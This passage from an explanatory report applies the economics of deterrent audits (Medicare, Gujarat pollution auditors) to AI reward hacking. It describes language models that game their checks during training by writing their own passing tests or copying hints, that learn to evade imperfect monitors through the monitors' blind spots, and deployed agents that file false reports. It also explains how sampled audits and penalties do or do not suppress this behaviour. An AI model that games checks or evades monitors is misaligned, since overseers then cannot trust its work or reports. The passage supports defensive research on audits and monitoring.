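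Four contractors each covered one region, and some audited far more than others. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a regional border. For example, contractors audited 1.44 percent of admissions at one Oklahoma hospital and an average of 5.42 percent at its neighbours in Kansas. A hospital with many doubtful stays attracts more audits, so Shi measured each hospital's exposure by the audit rate at the other hospitals in its state.

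Hospitals admitted 1.9 percent fewer Medicare patients by 2012 for each extra percentage point of admissions audited in 2011. Short stays fell by 4.6 percent, while longer ones barely changed. Total admissions fell by an average of 1.5 percent over 2011 to 2015, but this was not statistically significant, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The next table shows the money involved per hospital up to 2015 for each extra percentage point in the audit rate. It gives two sets of figures because Medicare later offered to return part of what it had taken if hospitals dropped their appeals.

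| | If Medicare returned 68% | If Medicare kept everything |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare's spending on audits | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Payments taken back | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Savings from deterred admissions | About $1.85 million | About $1.85 million |
| Savings per dollar of auditing | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings due to deterrence | 89% | 72% |
| Hospitals' costs per $1,000 saved | $218 | $178 |

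Medicare had judged the programme only by the payments it took back, which missed most of its value. Deterrence saved between $2.60 and $8 for every dollar taken back, while Shi cites a figure of 42 cents for the Danish tax experiment. Applying the results to the whole country gives savings of about $9 billion over five years, but this assumes that other hospitals respond like those near the borders, which tend to be smaller and more rural.

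The deterrent effect is also much larger than the simple formula predicts. The contractors took back the payment for an unnecessary stay but added no penalty, and only 37 percent of their manual reviews in 2011 found an overpayment. Suppose a short stay pays the hospital $6,000 and costs $4,000 to provide. With a 4 percent audit rate, the hospital loses an average of $89 per stay to audits, a small fraction of its $2,000 profit.

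Part of the explanation is that doubtful short stays faced a higher audit rate than average, because the contractors used software to find them. Hospitals may also have expected more audits in future. But many of the unnecessary admissions were probably mistakes, which hospitals had little reason to correct while Medicare paid for them. The slow fall in admissions supports this: it took about two years, whereas other studies found that spending drops almost at once after a crackdown on fraud. Hospitals that faced more audits were also more likely to install software that shows doctors whether a stay meets the insurer's rules.

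This cost hospitals about $455,000 each on the same basis as the table, or roughly five times what Medicare spent on the audits. Administrative costs jumped in 2011 and returned to normal after about a year, which fits a one-time purchase of software and training better than continuing paperwork. Careful hospitals had costs too, since they had to hand over records even for the 57 percent of manual reviews in 2011 that found nothing wrong. The audits do not seem to have driven hospitals out of business, since those with more audits were no more likely to close.

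Fewer admissions would be a bad result if the patients had needed them. To check whether they had, Shi used a 2013 rule that barred these audits for any stay that crossed two midnights, counting from the patient's arrival in the emergency department. A patient who arrives at 11 p.m. reaches the second midnight after 25 hours, but one who arrives at 1 a.m. has to stay for 47. A hospital could therefore face very different audit risks for two similar patients.

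After the rule took effect, the share of patients arriving after midnight whom Florida hospitals admitted fell by 0.7 percentage points overall and by about 5 points for patients of middling severity. These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. Return visits are a rough measure of health, and the Florida data don't record deaths. A less certain analysis of Medicare claims found no increase in deaths.

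Hospitals kept most of these patients under "observation", a status for people who stay in hospital without formal admission. So for some of the deterred admissions, the patient's classification changed as much as their care, and a full account of the savings has to subtract what Medicare pays for observation.

Admissions didn't rebound when Medicare scaled back the audits in 2014. Hospitals already had the new software, and contractors could look back three years if the audits resumed. But hospitals seem to have admitted more patients when they were sure of protection from audits. Under the two-midnight rule, admissions appear to have risen among patients who arrived before midnight, whose stays had become less likely to be audited.

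### Diagnosis audits with late penalties

RADV provides much weaker evidence on deterrence, because the penalties have been small or late. The recovery contractors took back $3.15 billion from hospitals in 2012 alone, while RADV continued to recover little from insurers.

The delays weaken the threat further. In 2026, CMS was still collecting records for payment year 2020. An insurer that keeps $1,000 for six years and earns 5 percent a year on it makes about $340. If it then repays the $1,000 without interest, it keeps the $340, so even a repayment that was certain from the start would take back only about three quarters of the money's original value.

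Error rates from targeted audits can't show whether insurers felt threatened, and the recent fall in coding intensity owes much to the new payment formula. We therefore can't tell from RADV's record whether prompt, extrapolated recoveries would deter upcoding. The Indonesian villages changed their behaviour before the final audits, so insurers might do the same if they believe that CMS will collect. One sign of this would be a fall in unsupported codes in random samples drawn soon after a credible announcement, especially if insurers started deleting old codes as well as adding fewer new ones.

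### Who pays the auditor

The deterrent also depends on auditors reporting what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants have to choose and pay a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. Before the experiment in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

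The researchers picked a random half of 473 plants, assigned each one an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it, where it would attract little attention. The reforms cut such reports by 80 percent. Some auditors worked in both halves of the experiment at the same time and reported more truthfully in the reformed half, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

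Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the reforms depend on each other. Without rechecks, a better-paid auditor could keep inventing readings, and rechecks would be less effective if plants could still reward lenient auditors by rehiring them.

Olken found a similar problem with anonymous forms that let villagers comment on the road project. When schools handed out the forms, missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points. When neighbourhood heads with ties to the village government handed them out, the comments were more favourable and missing spending didn't fall.

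Medicare's recovery contractors had the opposite incentive, to report too many errors, because they kept 9 to 12.5 percent of the payments they corrected. Medicare limited this by paying the fee only on amounts that survived appeal, but complaints from hospitals still led it to pause the programme. Brazil pays its auditors good salaries and selects them by examination. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, add that the auditors spend only two weeks in a municipality, which leaves local officials little time to win them over. Even when an honest audit found strong evidence of corruption, senior officials sometimes stayed in office.

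### Which effects need foresight

Many of these results depend on people expecting an audit. The Indonesian officials knew that auditors were coming, the Danish taxpayers read letters about audits, and some Brazilian mayors probably heard on the radio about audits of their neighbours. An announcement can't affect an AI model that has no information about it, and even a model that reads about audits in its instructions may not respond as a mayor would. A developer could test this by giving the model matched tasks that state different audit rates, much as the Danish authority did in its letters.

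Audits can shift cheating towards things that are harder to check. In Indonesia, villages reported prices almost exactly, and nearly all the missing money came from overstated quantities, which are harder for an auditor to verify. Officials may have planned this, but even without any planning, training can push a model towards hacks that the audit misses. Brazil's experience suggests that choosing at random what to examine, as well as whom, is a partial defence.

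Lenient auditing can also arise without anyone deciding to lie. If plants drop the auditors who report violations, the lenient ones end up with most of the work. An AI developer could also select a lenient judge by accident if it tried several AI judges and kept the one that approved its model's output most often. The Gujarat reforms suggest having someone outside the project choose the judge and recheck a random share of its verdicts.

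## Using sampled audits while a model is trained

An audit's effect on a model in training depends on how the training method uses rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses an answer's reward only in comparison with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, so a penalty that looks severe can have little effect.

### How GRPO turns rewards into changes

One step of GRPO works like this:

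1. The developer draws a batch of prompts, and the model writes *K* answers to each, often 8 or 16.
2. The quick check gives every answer a reward.
3. The training program compares each reward with the others in its group and calculates an advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Larger advantages have more influence, up to a cap on how far one update can go.

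The advantage of answer *i* is:

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − *m*) / (*s* + *ε*)

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the answer's reward, *m* is the average of the group's rewards, and *s* is the standard deviation of those rewards. The tiny number *ε* prevents division by zero. Some versions of GRPO skip the division and use *r<sub>i</sub>* − *m* alone, which matters a great deal for audits.

Suppose an answer earns 1.2 if it passes the quick check and 0.2 if it fails. In a group of eight with two passes, the average is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.463. Each pass has an advantage of (1.2 − 0.45) / 0.463, or +1.62, and each failure has −0.54. The advantage of a pass depends heavily on how many others there are:

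| Passes in a group of eight | Advantage of each pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 |
| 2 | +1.62 |
| 4 | +0.94 |
| 6 | +0.54 |
| 8 | 0 |

The quick check gives a hack the same reward as a correct answer, so the table applies to hacks too. Training reinforces a hack most when few other answers pass, which tends to happen on hard problems. If all eight answers pass, the group has no effect on the model.

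### What a caught hack should earn

An auditor has to choose which passing answers to check and what reward to give a caught hack. Let *a* be the reward for passing, *b* the reward for failing and *c* the correction value, which replaces *a* when the audit catches a hack.

Setting *c* equal to *b* gives a caught hack the same reward as any other failed answer, but this may not discourage hacking. In a group with four hacks and four honest failures, each hack has an advantage of +0.94 before the audit and each failure has −0.94. If an auditor catches all four hacks and gives them 0.2, every reward in the group is the same and every advantage is zero. Training then neither reinforces nor discourages these hacks, and it still reinforces hacks in the groups that nobody audited.

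A milder correction has no effect here. If the caught hacks get 0.7, halfway between passing and failing, the gap between hacks and failures halves, but so does the standard deviation, so the advantages stay at +0.94 and −0.94.

Li and colleagues instead use a "reflected" penalty, *c* = 2*b* − *a*, which is as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it. In the example it is 2 × 0.2 − 1.2, or −0.8. Each hack's advantage becomes −0.94 and each failure's +0.94, so the audited group pushes the model away from hacking as hard as it would have pushed towards it. Because advantages are divided by *s*, a penalty of −80 would have the same effect on this group as one of −0.8.

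### Random audits with a fixed penalty

Li and colleagues first tested these choices on programming problems from LeetCode, a practice website, using the small open model Qwen3-4B. Here the model can write the test function that grades it, and the audit runs the problem's real tests. The model had already learned to hack in about a quarter of its answers, and the researchers trained it for 40 more steps, with 16 answers to each of 16 problems per step. The reward was 3.5 for a pass and 0.5 for a failure, so the reflected penalty was −2.5.

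The researchers set a budget to audit about a third of the passing answers. In one design they picked single answers at random, and in another they picked whole groups at random. In a third they audited whole groups in order, starting with those that had the fewest passes. For example, suppose four groups have 1, 2, 5 and 12 passes, and the budget covers 6 of the 20. The auditor checks all 3 passes in the first two groups, then checks the whole group of 5 with probability 3/5, which makes 6 audits on average.

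The table shows the results for the last ten steps. Each row except the first covers three training runs.

| Passing answers audited | Reward for a caught hack | Share of answers that were hacks | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None caught | 53% | 0 |
| Random single answers | −2.5 | 46–56% | About 2,650 |
| Random groups | −2.5 | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |
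| All | 0.5 | 1–21% | Every pass |
| All | −2.5 | 0% | Every pass |

Random audits with a fixed penalty failed, and a rough calculation shows why. The model can add its own test function to an honest attempt at the problem. The function makes no difference if the attempt is correct, but if the attempt is wrong, it raises the reward from 0.5 to 3.5 unless an audit catches it. With a third of passes audited, adding the function to a wrong attempt earns an average of 0.67 × 3.5 + 0.33 × (−2.5), or about 1.5, which is three times what an honest failure earns. Cheating adds 3 points and getting caught subtracts 6, so by the deterrence rule for contractors, the auditor would have to check more than half of the passes.

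Starting with the groups that had the fewest passes worked because it used the same audit budget where hacks had the largest advantages. These audits also caught hacks more often, 55 to 63 percent of the time in the first five steps, compared with 44 to 46 percent when the researchers picked groups at random. As hacking fell, fewer answers passed, so the number of audits fell too.

The hack rate understates how far cheating had spread in the runs with random groups. By the end, 84 to 95 percent of the answers in those runs included a homemade test function. Many of these answers were correct and would have passed anyway, so the audit did not change their reward, and training kept reinforcing the habit. On problems not used in training, these models wrote their own tests in well over 90 percent of answers to both the easiest third and the hardest third. They hacked in 2 percent of answers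 to the easiest third and 32 percent of answers to the hardest, so an auditor who checked only easy problems would have missed how often they hacked on hard ones.

The reward given to caught hacks mattered as much as the choice of groups to audit. When the researchers audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step and gave caught hacks a reward of 0.5, 46 percent of answers late in training were hacks. With a reward of −2.5, only 0.04 percent were, though each figure comes from a single run.

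A budget of 20 percent of passes was also enough, but at 10 percent the method failed in both runs, which ended with 40 and 45 percent hacks. Raising the penalty to −11.5 at the 10 percent budget helped for a while. Hacking fell to 2 percent midway through, then rose to 10 percent by the end and to 45 percent after ten more steps. Becker's trade of fewer audits for heavier fines fails here because the division by *s* limits the effect of a heavier fine in an audited group, and the fine has no effect in unaudited groups.

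### Scaling up the penalty for unchecked hacks

Inverse-propensity weighting, the training version of extrapolation, offers a remedy for random audits by dividing the correction by the audit rate *p*. Instead of *c*, a caught hack gets:

*a* + (*c* − *a*) / *p*

Li and colleagues used this in Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task with a target that the model can replace. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the audit checked that its expression used the original numbers and reached the original target. Here *a* is 1.2, *c* is −0.8 and *p* is 0.28, so a caught hack gets:

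1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2) / 0.28 = −5.94

A hack then earns −5.94 with 28 percent probability and 1.2 otherwise. Its average is −0.8, the same as if the researchers audited everything.

The average reward is correct, but GRPO makes the average advantage wrong by dividing by the standard deviation. The next table shows the earlier group of four hacks and four failures when an audit of single answers catches only one hack.

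| | No audit | One hack caught, reward −5.94 | Whole group audited, reward −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught hack | None | −2.42 | −0.94 for all four |
| Uncaught hacks | +0.94 | +0.59 | None |
| Honest failures | −0.94 | +0.17 | +0.94 |

The penalty on the caught hack has almost reached its limit, an effect called saturation. In a group of eight, no advantage can fall below −7/√8, or about −2.47, because an extreme reward also increases the standard deviation that divides it. A reward of −6,000 would barely change the hack's advantage of −2.42.

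The huge penalty also pulls the group's average below zero, so the seven other answers score above average. Training rewards the three uncaught hacks for being in the same group as a caught one, and more than it rewards the honest failures. In about 27 percent of such groups, the audit would catch none of the four hacks, and each would keep its full advantage of +0.94.

Li and colleagues measure the net push towards hacking by adding up the hacks' advantages and dividing by the size of the group. In this group, the push is +0.468 without an audit and −0.468 with a full one. With an extrapolated penalty, which should reproduce a full audit, it is still slightly positive, averaging +0.016 over everything the sampled audit might catch.

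Training without the division fixes this, because the advantages are then proportional to the rewards. Late hacking in Countdown-Code stayed below 1 percent in all three runs with weighted penalties and no division. With the division, it was 19 percent in the only run.

The method can still work despite saturation. On the LeetCode problems, the formula gives a penalty of −11.5 for a 40 percent audit rate. With that penalty and the division in place, random audits of single answers suppressed hacking in one of two runs and left it at 14 percent in the other.

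Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026) propose a different fix in the blog post *Audit the group, not the patch*. As Li and colleagues describe it, they audit whole groups and scale up the change in the advantages, after the division has taken place. If *q* is the probability of auditing the group, each answer in an audited group gets:

advantage without audit + (advantage with audit − advantage without audit) / *q*

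In the example with *q* = 0.28, a hack's advantage is about −5.7 if the group is audited and +0.94 if it isn't. On average it is −0.94, the same as under a full audit. The advantage doesn't saturate because it isn't divided again.

Sakib and colleagues studied coding agents, with a project's full test suite as the audit. They measured how noisy different estimates were on a fixed set of past attempts, without training a model. They favoured groups with more passes to reduce noise. Li and colleagues instead audit the groups with the fewest passes first, because of what training would otherwise reinforce.

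When Li and colleagues trained models on the LeetCode problems, the group correction suppressed hacking in two of three runs and left it at 3.4 percent in the third. It also worked in a single run with a 10 percent budget, where the fixed penalty had failed. Random audits failed with a fixed penalty but mostly suppressed hacking when the researchers scaled up the corrections for the cases they hadn't checked, so random sampling was not the problem by itself.

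### The cost of a noisy correction

The scaled-up corrections had a different drawback in Countdown-Code, where the models hacked less but also learned less. The table compares their accuracy on 1,000 problems kept out of training with that of models trained by auditing the groups with the fewest passes first. The latter models answered roughly half correctly.

| Design | Late hacking | Accuracy, in percentage points |
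|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first, fixed penalty | Below 1% | Baseline |
| Random groups, fixed penalty (one run) | 50% | 5 lower |
| Random answers, weighted penalty, no division | Below 1% | 6 to 12 lower |
| Random groups, scaled-up advantages | 0.4–2.2% | 8 to 12 lower |
| The same, with more audits of groups with few passes (one run) | 0.3% | 1 lower |
| Every pass audited, fixed penalty | Below 2% | From 2 lower to 2 higher |

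On any given batch, the group correction has the same average effect as a full audit. The full audit did not reduce accuracy, so the loss must come from the random variation around that average. Choosing the audits less evenly recovered most of the lost accuracy, which supports this explanation. Li and colleagues could not determine which part of the variation caused the loss. Unfinished answers explain little of it. Some models wrote answers that ran past the length limit, but when the researchers let them continue, almost none of the answers they then finished were correct.

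An estimate that is right on average works for an auditor recovering money, but in training each noisy estimate changes the model before the next one arrives. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes gives steady corrections, although it gives a biased picture of all the hacks in a batch. In Countdown-Code, this method matched a full audit with 28 percent as many audits.

The method needs hacks to be concentrated in groups with few passes. In runs where caught hacks got only the failure reward, hacking spread until more than 80 percent of hacks were in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16, so the groups with the fewest passes contained no more hacks than randomly chosen groups. Starting audits late also seems to make the method less effective. With a 20 percent budget, it nearly eliminated LeetCode hacking when audits began after 80 steps of unaudited training. In a single run where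 they began after 120 steps, 31 percent of answers late in training were still hacks.

A developer may be able to test an audit design before training with it. Li and colleagues calculated each design's net push towards hacking on about 1,000 prompts, using the model from the start of training. The sign of this push correctly predicted the outcome in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded a prediction in advance. But the size of the push was a poor guide to the outcome. A more elaborate rule they tried, which audits only part of each group, produced a stronger push against hacking than the simpler method at every stage of a run, yet ended with more hacks. The test also takes many audits. Checking 1,000 Countdown-Code groups for a related purpose took 5,250, several times as many as a training run used.

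These results all come from two environments and models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Training lasted 40 steps, and many designs had only one run. The audit was a reliable program that the researchers could have run on every answer, so the experiments don't show what happens when audits are slow, expensive or often wrong.

### Correcting the update instead of the reward

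Moya and colleagues correct the update to the model and leave the rewards unchanged. Their method, projected audit correction, uses audits because they proved that the training record alone isn't enough to guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers.

A model has many adjustable numbers, and an update moves them all in some direction. Let *g* be the direction that most quickly increases the share of answers the quick check accepts, and *h* the direction that most quickly increases the share of hacks. The audits provide an estimate of *h*. Moving the model against *h* reduces hacking, but it may also make the model worse at answering correctly, because hacks and correct answers depend on many of the same numbers. The method therefore removes the part of *h* that lies along *g*, and moves against what is left:

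*v* = *h* − [(*g* · *h*) / (*g* · *g*)] × *g*

update = *g* − *λv*

The number *λ* sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model had only two adjustable numbers, with *g* = (1, 0) and *h* = (0.6, 0.8). Then *v* = (0, 0.8), so the correction changes only the second number and doesn't slow the rise in accepted answers. Accepted answers are either correct or hacks. If the correction lowers the share of hacks without changing the total share of accepted answers, it must raise the share of correct answers by the same amount.

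Theorem 5.1 gives conditions under which hacks become rarer and correct answers more common:

- The quick check accepts every correct answer.
- The shares of correct answers and hacks are both above zero and change smoothly as the model changes.
- The audits cover every hack that the model might produce.
- The correction outweighs the push towards hacks, which means that *λ*(*v* · *v*) is greater than *g* · *h*.

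In the two-number example, *λ* × 0.64 has to exceed 0.6, so *λ* must be above about 0.94.

This only describes what happens at one moment. For a guarantee over a whole period, the correction must also stay strong enough relative to the share of accepted answers that are hacks. If *κ* measures that strength and *D* is the greatest pressure towards hacking during the period, the share of hacks *q* at time *t* satisfies:

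*q*(*t*) ≤ *e*<sup>−*λκt*</sup> *q*(0) + [*D* / (4*λκ*)] × (1 − *e*<sup>−*λκt*</sup>)

The first term is what remains of the original hacks, and it shrinks with time. The second is a limit from continuing pressure. For instance, if *D* / (*λκ*) is 0.4, the bound settles at 10 percent. A stronger correction lowers this limit.

The theorem assumes exact directions and infinitely small steps, which no real training run has. Sampled audits don't cover every hack, but Moya and colleagues show that partial audits can still work if the audited hacks point in roughly the same direction as the rest. They also use inverse-propensity weighting to estimate *h*.

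They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a rule in the prompt. For example, if 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 11, the input 121122 becomes 211121211111. The quick check covers only the last two digits. Each prompt also contains a hint that ends correctly but is wrong earlier, so copying it is a hack.

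Before reinforcement learning, 30.5 percent of answers to test prompts were correct and 39.1 percent were hacks. After 20 rounds of GRPO without audits, the quick check accepted 99.4 percent of answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. With projected audit correction and a random quarter of accepted answers audited, 95.2 percent were correct and 4.4 percent were hacks. This took 72 audits per run. Auditing every accepted answer took about 293 audits per run and raised accuracy only to 97.2 percent. These figures are averages over five runs.

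The audits mattered more than the projection. Without the projection, the model ended slightly more accurate, at 96.1 percent with a quarter of accepted answers audited. The projection helped mainly at the start. With full audits, the model was 85 percent correct after five rounds with the projection and 66 percent without it.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Moya and colleagues almost eliminated hacks by auditing a random quarter of accepted answers, but hacking persisted when Li and colleagues audited a random third. The main difference is how they corrected the model. When auditing a quarter of answers, Moya and colleagues counted each caught hack as four, while Li and colleagues counted each one once in their failed LeetCode runs. When Li and colleagues scaled up their corrections, random audits mostly worked for them too.

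Moya and colleagues also made their correction unusually strong. They scaled the correction to match the size of the ordinary training step whenever the audits gave it a direction, with a minimum size for rounds when that step was tiny. Catching a single hack could therefore produce a full-sized correction, whereas a fixed penalty produces a weak one when the audits catch few hacks. The digit task was probably easier to correct too, because the prompts invited one obvious kind of hack, copying the hint.

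Li and colleagues also tried projected audit correction in Countdown-Code, with poor results. The original version ruined the model within one step, so they adapted it to their optimizer, the program that calculates each update. With the adapted version, 65 percent of answers late in training were hacks, compared with 15 percent without the projection. One likely reason is that the method still lets GRPO reward hacks, and the projection prevents the correction from slowing the rise in accepted answers, even when hacks are driving it. But they ran each version only once, and the original guarantees don't apply to the adapted version. The digit task shows that the method can work, but there is no evidence yet that it works reliably on harder tasks.

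### Penalties and screening with unreliable monitors

These experiments used audits that were always right. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), Wong, Engels and Nanda studied monitors that make mistakes, using the LeetCode environment that Li and colleagues later adopted. They checked every answer rather than a sample. When a monitor flagged an answer, they either penalized it or screened it out, excluding it from the update.

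Without a monitor, the trained model hacked on 79 percent of evaluation problems. With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced this to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9 percent. Screening removed the hacks but kept correct answers that also contained a test function the model had written itself, so the model included such functions more and more often. Li and colleagues saw a similar habit persist under random audits.

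The researchers then made the monitor wrong 10 percent of the time. Hacking took hold in one of the three runs with penalties, for an average of 15 percent. The penalty was 3 points, which reduced a flagged hack's reward from 3.5 to 0.5, the same as a failure. Once one hack in ten escaped, hacks earned an average of:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Hacking therefore still got a slightly higher average reward than failing. A penalty of 4 points would have reduced the average to −0.1. Setting the correction value equal to the failure reward removes the gain from hacking only if the monitor catches every hack.

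Some less accurate monitors did surprisingly well. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right only 80 percent of the time, but no penalty run with it ended in hacking. An AI judge was right only about half the time during training, but penalties based on its verdicts gave some protection because it flagged roughly 85 to 95 percent of the hacks. Hacking took hold in two of the three screening runs with the same judge. The share of hacks a monitor catches can matter more for stopping them than its overall accuracy.

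False alarms do more harm with penalties than with screening, though, because penalizing an honest answer discourages honest work, while screening it out only wastes that answer. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties. This suggests using penalties when findings are reliable and screening when many are doubtful, as long as enough answers remain after screening. In one run, screening removed over half of the answers, and the few hacks that got through had a large influence on each update.

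A developer could also train only on the audited groups, as Li and colleagues did in Countdown-Code. This stopped the hacking, but the model's answers became much longer, and a third of its answers to new problems reached the length limit without a result.

### Training a model on the audit's blind spots

Training on an audit's results can make the hacks that the audit always misses more attractive than they were before.

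Suppose a group of eight in Countdown-Code contains three hacks and five failures. Without an audit, each hack has an advantage of +1.21. Now an auditor checks all three hacks, catches two and gives them a reward of −0.8, but the third is of a kind that the audit can't detect. The advantage of the two caught hacks falls to −1.37, while that of the third rises to +1.76 because the audit has lowered the rewards it is compared with. Auditing more often or raising the penalty can't fix this, because the undetectable hack always keeps its full reward.

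Wong, Engels and Nanda saw signs of this in practice. Their AI judge was less accurate on long answers, and in one run with screening, the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens. The judge began to flag nearly everything, and the answers it let through were almost all hacks. In the runs where hacking took hold, monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. There were too few of these runs to establish that evasion caused the drop.

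Their 2026 paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, finds that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws. Monitors that gave the model more information suppressed hacking better, but models also evaded them more often. This is a dilemma for the auditor, since a correction works by giving the model information about what the audit catches. But better-designed monitors reduced hacking from between 70 and 100 percent to zero in two other environments, where models flattered users in medical chats or invented facts in biographies.

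A developer can check whether a model has learned to exploit the training audit's blind spots by running a second check whose verdicts are never used as rewards. If they were, the model could learn to exploit that check's blind spots too. The second check should work differently from the training audit, perhaps with human reviewers instead of an AI judge, and cover a random sample of the answers that the training audit has approved. If the training audit finds fewer and fewer hacks but the second check keeps finding as many, the model is probably learning to get past the audit. The developer can then repair the audit and train again.

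## Auditing the output of deployed AI systems

A developer who catches a hack during training can lower the reward for it, and the next update changes the model. After release the updates stop, so the model stays the same however many false reports an auditor finds. The model also has no money to lose, so the penalty has to fall on a person or organization that can do something about the model.

### Who bears the penalty

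Suppose the company in the earlier examples now rents its agents from a vendor, and an audit shows that too many of last quarter's 50,000 reports were false. The company has four main options.

| Consequence | Who bears it | What could change | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold part of the fee | The vendor | The vendor may rewrite the agents' instructions, add checks or retrain the model | Days for instructions, often months for retraining |
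| Withdraw permission for some tasks | The team that uses the agents | The agents stop doing those tasks but behave as before on the rest | At once |
| Reject a batch of work | Whoever delivered it | Someone has to redo the work, perhaps with the same model | Days |
| Use the findings in the next training run | The developer | The model itself | Often months |

Only retraining changes the model itself. New instructions can change how it behaves, but they don't always help. In the test that MIRI described, asking a model to use only the intended methods did not reduce its hacking.

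If 4.5 percent of reports are false and a better model is two quarters away, the company will receive another 4,500 false reports while it waits. It therefore needs a quick consequence as well as a slow one, and withdrawing permission is usually the quickest. A fee works best when the company is a large customer. A vendor with thousands of customers is unlikely to retrain a model because one of them paid less, and may find it easier to adjust the agents to pass that customer's audit.

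Rejecting batches gives a vendor a strong reason to improve, even before anyone has precisely estimated its rate of false reports or calculated what it owes. Suppose the company checks 60 random reports from each large batch and accepts the batch if no more than one is false. A vendor with 1 percent false reports gets 88 percent of its batches accepted. At 5 percent false, it gets 19 percent accepted, and at 10 percent, about 1 percent.

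### Stretching human audits with an AI auditor

People can rerun the work behind only a few hundred reports. An AI auditor can read all 50,000, but it makes mistakes, so the share it flags may be too high or too low. The company can have people check a random sample of the same reports, measure how far off the AI is on average, and correct the overall figure:

corrected rate = AI rate on all reports + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) in the sample

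A verdict is 1 for a false report and 0 for a sound one. Suppose the AI flags 3,000 of the 50,000 reports, or 6 percent. People check a random sample of 400 and find 16 false reports. The AI caught 13 of those, missed 3, and flagged 9 sound reports. The average difference, human verdict minus AI verdict, is (3 − 9) / 400, or −1.5 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 percent, or 2,250 false reports.

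The human audits alone would have given 4 percent. The corrected figure is higher because the sample happened to contain a slightly smaller share of suspicious reports than the full list. The AI flagged 5.5 percent of the sample and 6 percent of the full list.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published this method in 2023 as *Prediction-powered inference*. Its standard error is:

*SE* = √(*s<sub>f</sub>*² / *N* + *s<sub>d</sub>*² / *n*)

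Here *s<sub>f</sub>* is the standard deviation of the AI's verdicts on all *N* reports, and *s<sub>d</sub>* is the standard deviation of the differences between the human and AI verdicts on the *n* reports people audited. The first term is tiny in this example, and it disappears if the company wants the rate only for these 50,000 reports, because the AI has read them all. The standard error is then about 0.86 percentage points, and the 90 percent interval runs from 3.1 to 5.9 percent.

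With human audits alone, the standard error would have been 0.98 points. Having the AI auditor read 50,000 reports made the 400 human audits about as informative as 520. The gain is modest because the AI auditor's mistakes (12 in the sample) are nearly as common as the false reports it is looking for (16).

A later version called PPI++ gives the AI's verdicts a weight, which the auditor estimates from the sample:

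corrected rate = human rate in the sample + weight × (AI rate on all reports − AI rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the AI. The next table shows the expected standard errors for 400 human audits if 4.5 percent of reports are false.

| AI auditor | False reports caught | Sound reports flagged | Standard error, original method | Standard error, best weight |
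|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 1.04 points | 1.04 points |
| Similar to the one above | 80% | 2.5% | 0.90 points | 0.76 points |
| Accurate | 95% | 0.5% | 0.42 points | 0.40 points |
| Flags far too much | 80% | 25% | 2.21 points | 1.00 points |

Without the weight, using a bad AI auditor makes the company's estimate worse than not using one. Combining 400 human audits with the accurate AI auditor gives an estimate about as precise as 2,500 human audits alone.

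The method works however biased the AI auditor is, as long as the sample people audit is random, their verdicts are right, and the AI auditor works the same way on every report. The last condition is easy to break, because an AI auditor's strictness can depend on the wording of its instructions. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot unsound research proposals, the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B caught 5.4 percent of the unsound ones with a standard prompt and 55.6 percent with an aggressive one. It accepted every sound proposal with the standard prompt but only 74.4 percent with the aggressive one. The correction works with either prompt, but not if the prompt changes after people have audited the sample. The company also shouldn't use the same 400 reports to improve the prompt and to calculate the correction, since the AI would look more accurate on those reports than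 on the rest.

Several papers from 2026 deal with the same problem for language models that grade other models' outputs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) both cite prediction-powered inference, along with an older approach from medicine that estimates how common a disease is from an unreliable test. If planted hacks show that the AI auditor catches 80 percent of false reports and wrongly flags 2.5 percent of sound ones, the medical formula gives:

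(6 − 2.5) / (80 − 2.5) = 4.5 percent

This needs no human audits of the new reports, but it assumes that the agents' own hacks are as easy to catch as the planted ones.

A corrected rate is enough to adjust a vendor's fee, but it doesn't identify the false reports. In the sample, 9 of the 22 reports that the AI flagged were sound. If the same proportion holds for all 3,000 flags, more than 1,200 of them are mistakes, so a person should confirm a flag before the company acts on that report.

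### Work with no test to run

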